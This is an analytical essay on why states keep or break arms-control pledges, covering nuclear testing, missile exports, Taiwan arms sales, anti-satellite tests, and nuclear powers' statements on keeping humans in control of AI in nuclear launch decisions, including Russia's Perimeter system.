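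The F-16 sale broke the American promise if it is judged as strictly as Xi's words on the Spratlys. The United States made the sale openly, relying on an interpretation that China had never accepted. It has not withdrawn the communique. At the 2015 press conference, Obama reaffirmed a policy based on this and two other communiques with China, and on the Taiwan Relations Act, a 1979 law that provides for supplying Taiwan with defensive arms. An American president can therefore cite a law to justify sales that the communique was supposed to reduce. Annual arms sales to Taiwan grew from $153 million in 1990 to more than $1.86 billion in 2000.

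China's other grievance is that American accusations have sometimes been false. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. President Jiang Zemin personally assured the American ambassador that it was not. After about three weeks at sea, the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where American, Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched the cargo and found nothing. Washington did not apologise. Some Chinese officials who had privately believed the American intelligence lost their trust in it.

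Linking Taiwan to weapons exports sometimes helped Washington too. Around the summit of October 1997, President Bill Clinton privately assured Jiang that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. China promised to stop selling Iran anti-ship cruise missiles, which the MTCR did not cover, after delivering about 150 of the 400 that Iran had ordered. Jiang agreed over his military's objections. The following year American officials offered to withhold the more advanced type of missile defence from Taiwan if China ended all missile cooperation with Iran. Beijing wanted the United States to withhold every type, and the talks produced no deal.

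## What separates the pledges that held from those that did not

The table compares 32 pledges. The gain from breaking a pledge is what the state stood to win when it could choose whether to break it. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate some pledges differently.

| Pledge | Precision of the act | Who could see a breach | Gain from breaking it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
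| United States, 1958–59: suspend nuclear tests until a set date | Fairly precise | Anyone with instruments, if the test was large | Moderate | Kept until it expired |
| Soviet Union, 1959: no tests unless the West tests | Fairly precise | Anyone with instruments, if the test was large | High by 1961 | Openly withdrawn at a day's notice, with its condition unmet |
| United States and Soviet Union: respect the 150-kiloton cap of 1974 before ratifying it | Precise | Seismologists, with some error | Moderate | Kept, as far as is known |
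| Soviet Union, 1985: halt tests and invite the United States to join | Precise | Anyone with instruments | Moderate | Kept for 18 months, then openly withdrawn |
| United States and Russia, since the early 1990s: no tests | Precise | Anyone for large tests, nobody for tiny ones | Low | Kept for large tests, impossible to determine for tiny ones |
| China, since 1996: no tests | Precise | Anyone for large tests, nobody for tiny ones | Low, then rising | Impossible to determine |
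| China, 1964: no first use of nuclear weapons | Precise | Everyone, but only in a war | Low in peacetime | Kept, but never severely tested |
| Soviet Union, 1982: no first use | Precise | Everyone, but only in a war | Low in peacetime | Emptied of effect, then openly withdrawn |
| China and Russia, 1994: no first use against each other | Precise | Everyone, but only in a war | Low in peacetime | Kept, but never severely tested |
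| United States, 1969: no biological weapons | Precise once it covered toxins | Insiders | Low | Kept, apart from one CIA store of toxin |
| Soviet Union, 1972: no biological weapons | Precise on weapons, loose on research | Insiders | High for its sponsors | Secretly broken |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1972: limit missile defences | Precise | Satellites | High | A Soviet radar broke it; Washington later withdrew openly |
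| United States, 1979–86: respect the SALT II limits | Precise | Satellites | Low, then rising | Openly withdrawn |
| Soviet Union, from 1979: respect the SALT II limits | Precise on totals, disputed on new missile types | Satellites | Low | Main ceilings kept, one missile disputed |
| Soviet Union (later Russia) and United States, 1987: no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Precise | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence agencies | High | Russia secretly broke it, on strong evidence; Washington then withdrew openly |
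| Russia, 2019: deploy no such missiles before American ones | Loose about the 9M729 | Satellites, in part | Low, then rising | Openly withdrawn |
| Russia, since 2023: keep the New START limits without inspections | Precise | Satellites for launchers, hardly anyone for warheads | Low | Apparently kept for launchers, impossible to determine for warheads |
| United States, 1991: withdraw tactical nuclear weapons and destroy many | Fairly precise | Hardly anyone, once they were in storage | Low | Kept so far |
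| Soviet Union and Russia, 1991–92: withdraw tactical nuclear weapons and destroy many | Loose on numbers and storage | Neighbours for the withdrawal, hardly anyone for the destruction | Low | Withdrawal from the other republics kept, destruction impossible to determine |
| Russia, 1992: no more long-range nuclear cruise missiles for ships | Precise | Intelligence agencies | Low, then rising | Broken in plain view |
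| Russia, 1994: respect Ukraine's borders | Precise | Everyone | High | Broken in plain view, with denials |
| Russia, United States and Britain, 1994: no nuclear attack on Ukraine | Precise | Everyone | Low | Kept so far |
| Russia, United States and Britain, 1994: consult over Ukraine | Loose | Everyone | Low | Russia refused; the others consulted in 2014 |
| United States and Russia, 1994, and United States and China, 1998: aim no missiles at each other | Precise | Nobody outside | None | Emptied of effect, compliance impossible to determine |
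| Five nuclear powers, 2022: a nuclear war must never be fought | Names no act | Everyone, but only after a nuclear war | None | Kept in letter but emptied of effect |
| Russia and China, 2023: no nuclear weapons stationed abroad | A principle, perhaps not a promise | Everyone | Moderate | Russia announced the opposite within days |
| China, 1991–92: observe missile export guidelines | Loose | Intelligence agencies | High | Disputed, after M-11s reached Pakistan |
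| China, 1994: export no complete missiles of this class | Precise | Intelligence agencies | Low by then | Kept, as far as is known |
| China, 1998 and 2000: no help with building nuclear-capable missiles | Fairly precise | Intelligence agencies, often late | High | Secretly broken, if American intelligence is right |
| China, 2015: no cyber theft for commercial advantage | Precise, but dependent on motive | Security firms and intelligence agencies | High | Partly kept, then secretly broken if American charges are right |
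| China, 2015: no militarisation of the Spratly Islands | One undefined word | Anyone with satellite images | High | Broken in plain view, with denials |
| United States, 1982: limit and reduce arms sales to Taiwan | Precise on the level, disputed on conditions | Everyone | High | Broken in plain view, on a disputed reading |

Some of these endings fit none of the usual five outcomes, because a government openly acted against its pledge but never withdrew it.

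### What a breach was worth

The gain from breaking a pledge matches the outcomes more closely than any other factor in the table. None of the ten pledges with a high gain clearly held. For four others, the gain was low at first and rose later. Governments ended or broke three of those, and the fourth is China's disputed halt to testing. Of the remaining 18 pledges, governments dropped or acted against only four: the Soviet test halt of 1985, the Soviet no-first-use pledge, the promise to consult over Ukraine, and the 2023 statement on weapons abroad.

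This is partly circular, because the clearest evidence that a government wanted something is often that it took it. A fairer test is whether there were signs of demand before the breach, and in several of the high-gain cases there were. Soviet crews had been preparing test sites for months before August 1961. Pakistan was negotiating for M-11 missiles three years before China first promised to observe the export guidelines, and Russia's parliament claimed Sevastopol a year before the Budapest Memorandum.

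The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to explain this way, because its sponsors had more to gain from it than the country did.

Gorbachev's test halt is an exception in the other direction, although he gave up less than it seems. Bidgood and Revill point out that Soviet missile modernisation had slowed by then and that only one new programme began in the 1980s, while the United States was building a new generation of weapons. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit also suggests that Moscow hoped limits on testing would hold back American work on space weapons.

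If governments mostly keep the promises that demand little of them, the promises themselves may not affect what governments do. Political scientists have studied this problem with treaties, which are numerous enough for statistical analysis. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which members undertake not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Earlier research had shown that countries that accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions. Von Stein estimated the decision to accept and the later behaviour together, to account for unrecorded differences between countries that affect both. She found that the commitment itself did little to constrain states once she accounted for whatever had led them to accept it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, matching similar countries that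 had and had not accepted the article, and still found an effect.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) studied the Nonproliferation Treaty. Because willing countries sign first, they adjusted for an estimate of how inclined each country was to join treaties in general. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms promise can change behaviour, but it is contested. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that studies of the treaty have reached varying results and asks whether statistics can answer the question at all. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons and nearly all have joined the treaty, so useful comparisons are scarce. The treaty also comes with inspections of members' nuclear plants, which most of the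 pledges in the table lack.

### Why rivals rarely let each other look

How easily a breach can be detected explains how a pledge ends better than whether it lasts. Governments secretly broke, or probably broke, four pledges that only insiders, security firms or intelligence agencies could check at the time. Where satellites or seismometers could detect a breach, governments more often announced their withdrawal or acted openly. But the United States kept its renunciation of biological weapons, which hardly any outsider could check, while China armed the Spratlys in view of commercial satellites.

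States seldom accept inspections, even though inspections seem to be the answer to secret breaches. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might arm and another watches it. For a deal to work, the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that the other state will not try it. What the watcher learns must also not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

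For a deal without inspections, the model's condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two states save from the deal, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. W is the value to the cheat of being armed, V is what the cheat would get if caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation.

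In an invented example that ignores discounting, S is 10, arming costs 1, and arming has a 10 percent chance of success. The watcher needs to detect only about 22 percent of failed attempts if success is worth 40 more than punishment, but about 78 percent if it is worth 90 more. Because the need for monitoring rises with the value of success, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons would matter less. This also helps explain why the United States was calm about New START, where a small Russian excess over 1,550 warheads would have changed little.

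Coe and Vaynman tested the model against records of three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspecting that office would have shown the United States, which was trying to overthrow him, how to get past his guards. Britain resisted inspections of its forces between the world wars for fear of exposing what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The eventual treaty had narrower inspections, and American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of permitted ones.

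The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates the stakes, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending inspections could have prevented. The study also explains which deals states make better than which deals they keep. It predicts that states will not agree to limits without inspections when their own intelligence is too weak to detect cheating, but they did so in the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The United States signed because it had already given up the weapons, and the Soviet Union then cheated, largely as the model would predict.

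The interwar naval treaties are another difficulty. Coe and Vaynman treat them as a success for spying because governments thought they could easily count large warships, but Downs and colleagues found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both accounts can be right if spies noticed whole ships but missed extra tonnage, which officials at the time regarded as marginal.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that more effective monitoring can sometimes make cooperation harder. If a better sensor finds banned weapons but also locates the permitted ones that a state relies on to survive an attack, that state has more reason to keep the sensor out.

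### Wording, reciprocity and war

Precise wording made breaches easier to identify but did little to prevent them. The Soviet Union built germ weapons despite a total ban, and Russia broke an exact range limit on missiles. Vague wording mainly let governments avoid admitting a breach, as when China left "militarization" undefined. China's missile promises are the best evidence that precision helps, because its exports of complete missiles stopped after the wording became more precise, but by then those sales were also worth less.

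Canfil's *Convergent Flexibility* studies how lawyers apply old rules to new technology. In a randomised trial, he asked trained legal professionals to write opinions while he varied the novelty of the technology, the precision of the law and the political incentives. He argues that whether states contest a rule depends on how far their interests diverge as well as on how new the technology is. The M-11 dispute fits this argument, since the missile raised no new legal problem and the two governments wanted different things.

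Reciprocity explains more than wording does about which pledges held. The SALT II ceilings and the New START launcher limits survived for years without a working treaty because each government could see that it was still getting something in return. The exchange of Ukrainian warheads for Russian reactor fuel worked for the same reason. CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, notes that arms control can even succeed through tacit agreement, without a declaration. In March 2026, according to Dmitry Stefanovich in the study by Bidgood and Revill, Washington and Moscow still seemed to be informally observing the New START limits, although only Moscow had promised to.

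Some pledges did not depend on reciprocity. Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, and Bush would have carried out most of his 1991 cuts without Soviet cuts in return. Reciprocity does little against secret cheating, so it works best where each side can see what the other is doing.

Bidgood and Revill studied how states respond when one of them acts first. They compared Gorbachev's test halt, the 1991 initiatives and Nixon's renunciation on factors including relations between the powers, domestic politics, weapons development and how leaders announced each step. They found that responses often come late and in a different form. Gorbachev's first test halt did not lead the United States to stop testing, but his second, in October 1991, prompted the bill in Congress that stopped American testing a year later. They also concluded that rivals must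 already trust each other a fair amount to read such a step correctly. Talmadge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about no-first-use pledges.

The study recommends taking steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, giving private notice before any announcement, and acting when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. It acknowledges that three American and Soviet cases cannot support general rules. None of the three initiatives was Chinese, and the study mainly examines whether an initiative drew a response, not whether the state that launched it kept its word.

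War and acute crisis explain only some of the failures. The Berlin crisis helped to end the first test moratorium, and the war in Ukraine helped to end inspections under New START. But the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme during détente, China armed the Spratlys in peacetime, and Bush sold fighters to Taiwan during an election campaign. Some promises have also survived fighting. Russia has not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Rabia Akhtar notes in the same study that India's and Pakistan's halts to testing, declared after their 1998 tests, have outlasted repeated crises. In the May 2025 crisis, Indian airstrikes reached deep inside Pakistan (Perry World House, 2026).

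These examples provide little evidence about promises that only matter in war, such as China's no-first-use pledge. For promises about weapons in peacetime, whether a state keeps its word depends most on how much it values what it gives up, and next on whether each side can see the other reciprocate. Visibility alone mainly affects how states break a promise, and precise wording matters least.

### American, Russian and Chinese conduct

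When the United States has abandoned a commitment, it has usually done so openly. It gave notice before exceeding the SALT II limits and before leaving the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles. It has also interpreted its own words loosely, most clearly over arms sales to Taiwan. The only proven secret breach among the American cases is the CIA's retention of a small store of toxin. Washington also avoided breaches by not making some promises that others made, such as no first use, and by letting its first test moratorium expire on schedule.

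Moscow committed the most serious secret breach, its biological weapons programme, and probably the clearest secret breach of a missile treaty. It also withdrew openly from its 1959 test pledge, its no-first-use pledge and its missile moratorium, though it gave between one day's and several months' notice. The main point in its favour is Gorbachev's unilateral halt to nuclear testing.

China's disputes with Washington have more often been about what the words of a pledge meant, as with the M-11 missile and the Spratly Islands. This may be partly because China was usually the weaker side and made these promises under pressure, whereas it wrote its no-first-use pledge itself. But if the American charges about missile parts and cyber theft are right, some of China's breaches were secret and did not involve disputed wording.

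These differences partly reflect how much outsiders can find out about each country. American journalists, courts and congressional committees expose some of their government's conduct, and Soviet archives and defectors revealed much about the Soviet Union's. Outsiders have had no comparable access to Chinese files. Most of the accusations against China also come from American intelligence, which was right about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak but wrong about the cargo of the Chinese ship *Yinhe*.

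The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues instead that Washington plays down violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Reagan's years of observing SALT II give this some support, as do the five years between the public charge about Russia's missile and the American withdrawal. But the United States left the treaty on missile defences without accusing Russia of a current breach, and it sometimes tolerated violations to get something else it wanted more.

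### Why limits usually follow the weapons

Nearly all of the pledges in the table concern weapons that at least one side already had. *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026), argues that states rarely restrict a technology before anyone has it because of secrecy. A state with an early lead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so it cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. While it believes it is well ahead, it sees no reason to give up its lead. By the time it learns otherwise, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the state is stuck in a competition it cannot win.

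Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to think their lead will be short. He supports this with a formal model in which states learn about each other as they compete, two little-known cases (weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea), and data on early restrictions since 1850. *The Opacity Trap* (2026), also by Canfil, addresses the same question. Perry World House cites it on a related obstacle, the wish to stay flexible while adopting a new technology.

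The argument fits Nixon's worry that cheap biological weapons would spread and erode the American advantage in expensive weapons. But Canfil's two cases support it less than they seem to, because neither kind of weapon had shown much military promise when governments restricted them by treaty in the 1970s. The low value of what states gave up could explain those treaties just as well as foresight does.

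### Submarines in 1941 and satellites since 2007

The rules on submarine warfare were much harder to obey in war than in peace. A protocol signed in London in November 1936 forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless the weather was suitable and land or another vessel was near. The United States, Britain and Japan signed, and Germany joined within weeks.

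The submarine warfare rules were binding and precise, and survivors could report a breach. Keeping them required no sacrifice in peacetime, but in war a submarine that surfaced to give warning lost surprise and exposed itself to guns and aircraft. Few submarines had room to take a merchant ship's crew aboard. German submarines were sinking ships without warning soon after war broke out in 1939. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

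The order came too soon to be a response to a Japanese submarine campaign, so a breakdown of reciprocity does not explain it well. Japan depended on imports by sea, and sinking its merchant ships was one of the few ways the United States could strike back at once, so war suddenly made the forbidden act very valuable. The United States also did not formally renounce the rules, departing from its usual practice of open withdrawal. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules but declined to base his sentence on those violations, citing British orders and the American campaign in the Pacific.

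The American pledge on anti-satellite tests has so far been much easier to keep. China, the United States and Russia have each destroyed a satellite, but none had promised not to at the time. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In 2008 the United States shot down a failing spy satellite, low enough that most of the debris soon fell back to Earth. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

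In April 2022 the Biden administration promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched directly from Earth. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022, with Russia and China voting against. In the study by Bidgood and Revill, Sarah Erickson reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have also supported it and that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider making it legally binding. Tong Zhao, in the same study, thinks Moscow and Beijing might have objected less if another country had proposed it. In the RSIS commentary, Simon Cleobury likewise wrote that no country opposed the idea in principle but that some did not want to support an American initiative.

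The United States has kept the pledge, and no country is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with such a missile since the Russian test. The pledge can hardly explain why Russia and China have refrained, since neither has joined it. All three countries have shown that they can hit a satellite, and they can keep practising by aiming at an empty point in space. Debris also endangers their own satellites, and the United States has the most to lose. As Cleobury points out, everyone would notice another destructive test, but a government could prepare for one in secret. The United States could still shoot down an enemy satellite in a war, because the pledge covers only tests.

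## What the nuclear powers have said about AI and the decision to launch

Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, or at least of decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea and calls the result a "broad but loose consensus".

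The consensus is loose because the statements cover different steps in a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and officers judge whether it is real. Advisers then give the leader options, and the leader decides. A communications system carries the order to crews, who check that it is genuine and fire. Governments could use AI at any of these steps, so a promise about the leader's decision alone does not restrict its use at the others.

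### Ten statements compared

| Statement | Central words | Warning and advice | Leader's decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned | Covered | Unclear |
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Covered | Assumed | Covered |
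| United States, posture review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Covered | Assumed | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| United States, defence law for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not mentioned | Assumed | Covered |
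| Pakistan, comment to the UN, 2025 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Not mentioned | Unclear | Covered in general terms |
| India, Geneva speech, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
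| United States, national report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" decisions | Covered | Assumed | Covered |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |

The United States, Britain and France promised the most, in a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty in August 2022. They pledged to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers the order and the launch. The paper doesn't say that a human makes the decision itself, presumably because the three governments took that for granted. It also leaves each government to judge which actions are "critical". Two months later, the American Nuclear Posture Review applied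 the promise to ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026 in slightly different words. Its report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but omits the 2022 reference to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2022 text requires a human to be involved in each critical action, whereas one officer who reads a computer's assessment before passing it on might be enough to satisfy the 2026 text. Nothing suggests that the administration meant to loosen the promise, but a later administration could use the new wording to do so.

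The American law is narrower than either text. Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out the president's nuclear orders, but it did not require a human to check the warning that leads to such an order. A president can't drop a law as easily as a policy review, but this law is only a statement of policy about what "should" happen.

The sentence that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could automate its warning system, let software choose the options and give the leader a single recommendation to approve within minutes, and still comply. India's and Pakistan's statements have the same gap, although India's "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" might also include raising the alert level or moving warheads. Pakistan has separately endorsed the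 broader Western wording.

China's white paper discusses military AI in general. It says that humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" but does not say which weapons systems are "relevant", so the Lima sentence remains China's clearest commitment on nuclear use. Russia's report presents human judgement as existing practice, under strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. An unofficial translation of the report gives humans a "decisive role", which could mean that they make every important choice or only the last one.

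Even the term "in the loop" is less precise than it sounds. In 2012 the Pentagon defined a category of weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop a weapon that does not need human approval to attack. These definitions are hard to apply to warning and advice, because an analyst who reads a satellite report does not select or authorise anything. Su, Wan and colleagues found in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that states agree on keeping human control but have not defined which actions require it.

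### China, Russia and the Seoul summit

In the spring of 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge, which he described as a commitment that humans had total control over nuclear weapons, according to The News International. That September, about 60 of roughly 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the phrase about "informing and executing" decisions. China attended but did not endorse the text, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

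Two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. He may have preferred it because it did not cover warning and advice, where China is building new systems, or because he would rather make the promise directly to an American president than sign a text that others had drafted. The public evidence does not show which. China agreed with the United States only on the decision to launch, which no government was openly proposing to automate.

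In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection has some merit, because China armed the Spratly Islands after promising not to pursue "militarization", another undefined word. But Russia has not offered its own definition, and "decisive role" is no clearer than the terms it rejects.

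### The votes at the United Nations

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), is not legally binding. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command and control systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that no command system using AI will start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself, and asks them to tell other governments how they put those policies into practice.

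A committee of the Assembly approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

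The three Western powers voted against a demand close to their own promise. In a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), they objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, then repeated their 2022 pledge almost word for word. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that the opponents did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about how they should behave. This seems plausible, because publishing how a policy works in practice would reveal more than restating the policy.

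The US vote also reflected a wider change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked leading to "a global governance regime". The United States reaffirmed its own nuclear pledge six months later, so its vote is weak evidence that it wants to give AI control of its weapons.

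Other governments criticised the resolution for different reasons. Pakistan thought it overlooked dangers from AI outside nuclear command and control. Japan said it abstained because the text should balance risks and opportunities, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over nuclear powers that rejected it anyway. Switzerland also voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically.

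The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026, but other meetings that year made little progress. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that Russia was holding up talks in Geneva on rules for autonomous weapons in general. Governments agreed the next day to start drafting rules but did not decide whether these would be binding. On 4 December the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine had boycotted the meeting.

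### What Trump and Xi agreed

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States should ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and interprets the post as a sign of his long-standing opposition to restrictions.

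The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Axios reported that Washington also announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI. The channel could help if an AI system caused an alarming accident, but it gives neither government a way to check how the other uses AI in its nuclear forces.

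Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way statement with Vladimir Putin. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that humans should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

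Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. He did not mention nuclear weapons or say what makes a military action "major", but a nuclear strike would surely count. His version is also weaker, because it requires only that a human be involved and, taken literally, accepts that AI will make military decisions.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke described in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That repeats Xi's general remark from September and does not confirm a specific promise about military operations. American officials had described China's missile promises of the 1990s more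 broadly than Beijing had worded them, and the resulting disagreements lasted for years. The Lima sentence is a firmer basis for holding China to its word, because both governments published it and neither has withdrawn it.

### Where AI could enter the process

Outsiders know little about how far nuclear forces already use AI. Governments keep their command systems secret and define "command and control" differently. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software. The American definition includes the whole infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore promise human control over "command and control" and have different systems in mind.

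Researchers mostly discuss three uses for AI. In warning, it could sort through satellite and radar data to spot a launch sooner. In planning, it could find targets and adjust strike plans as they move. In command and communications, it could summarise information for leaders, recommend actions and help pass messages through a damaged network. Several governments have explored using AI in early warning, but Su and colleagues had not found such work directly linked to existing plans to launch before enemy missiles land. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders decide faster but must never make the decisions for them.

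A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows why human involvement matters as much in missile warning as in the decision to launch. In September of that year, the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The Western pledge of 2022 would require a human in a post like his if the government regarded the work as critical, but the Lima sentence would let a government use software in that post instead, as long as a human leader still gave the order.

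Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile forces, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. A leader with so little time can do little more than accept or reject the warning system's report, so the leader's decision may add only a weak check.

AI can also affect a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command and control. India fired conventional BrahMos missiles at Pakistan during the two countries' conflict in May 2025. Su and colleagues write that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition, and that one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Neither country's pledge covers such a case. Pakistan said the UN resolution had overlooked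 this kind of danger.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, is the existing system hardest to reconcile with these pledges. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders before they could give an order. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that the system was still on duty.

In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how the system works, drawing on interviews with people who knew it. The leaders switch it on in a crisis. It then monitors home territory for signs of nuclear explosions and checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the high command, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can fire special rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These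 rockets broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly across the country.

Accounts differ on whether Perimeter needs the officers in order to launch. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership rejected it. Other accounts describe a system that can launch by itself once switched on. Outsiders do not know how Russia has changed Perimeter since the 1980s. Moscow has some reason to leave unclear whether the system is automatic, because an enemy planning to kill Russia's leaders would find an automatic response more frightening. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Trump.

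If Hoffman is right, a human still makes the final choice in Perimeter, which would satisfy a plain promise of human control over the decision. The system fits less well with Russia's 2026 report, which stresses oversight by the top leadership, because it is meant for use when those leaders are dead. Perimeter's defenders can reply that the leaders exercise control when they switch it on. They also argue that it makes a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is true.

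If the system can launch without the officers, the only human decision is the earlier one to switch it on. Few people would call that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though it could be called a conditional decision to use them. Leaders would be deciding before they knew whether an attack would come or who would be responsible, and sensors would later determine whether one had occurred. Such a system would also conflict with the broader Western wording, which Russia has never accepted.

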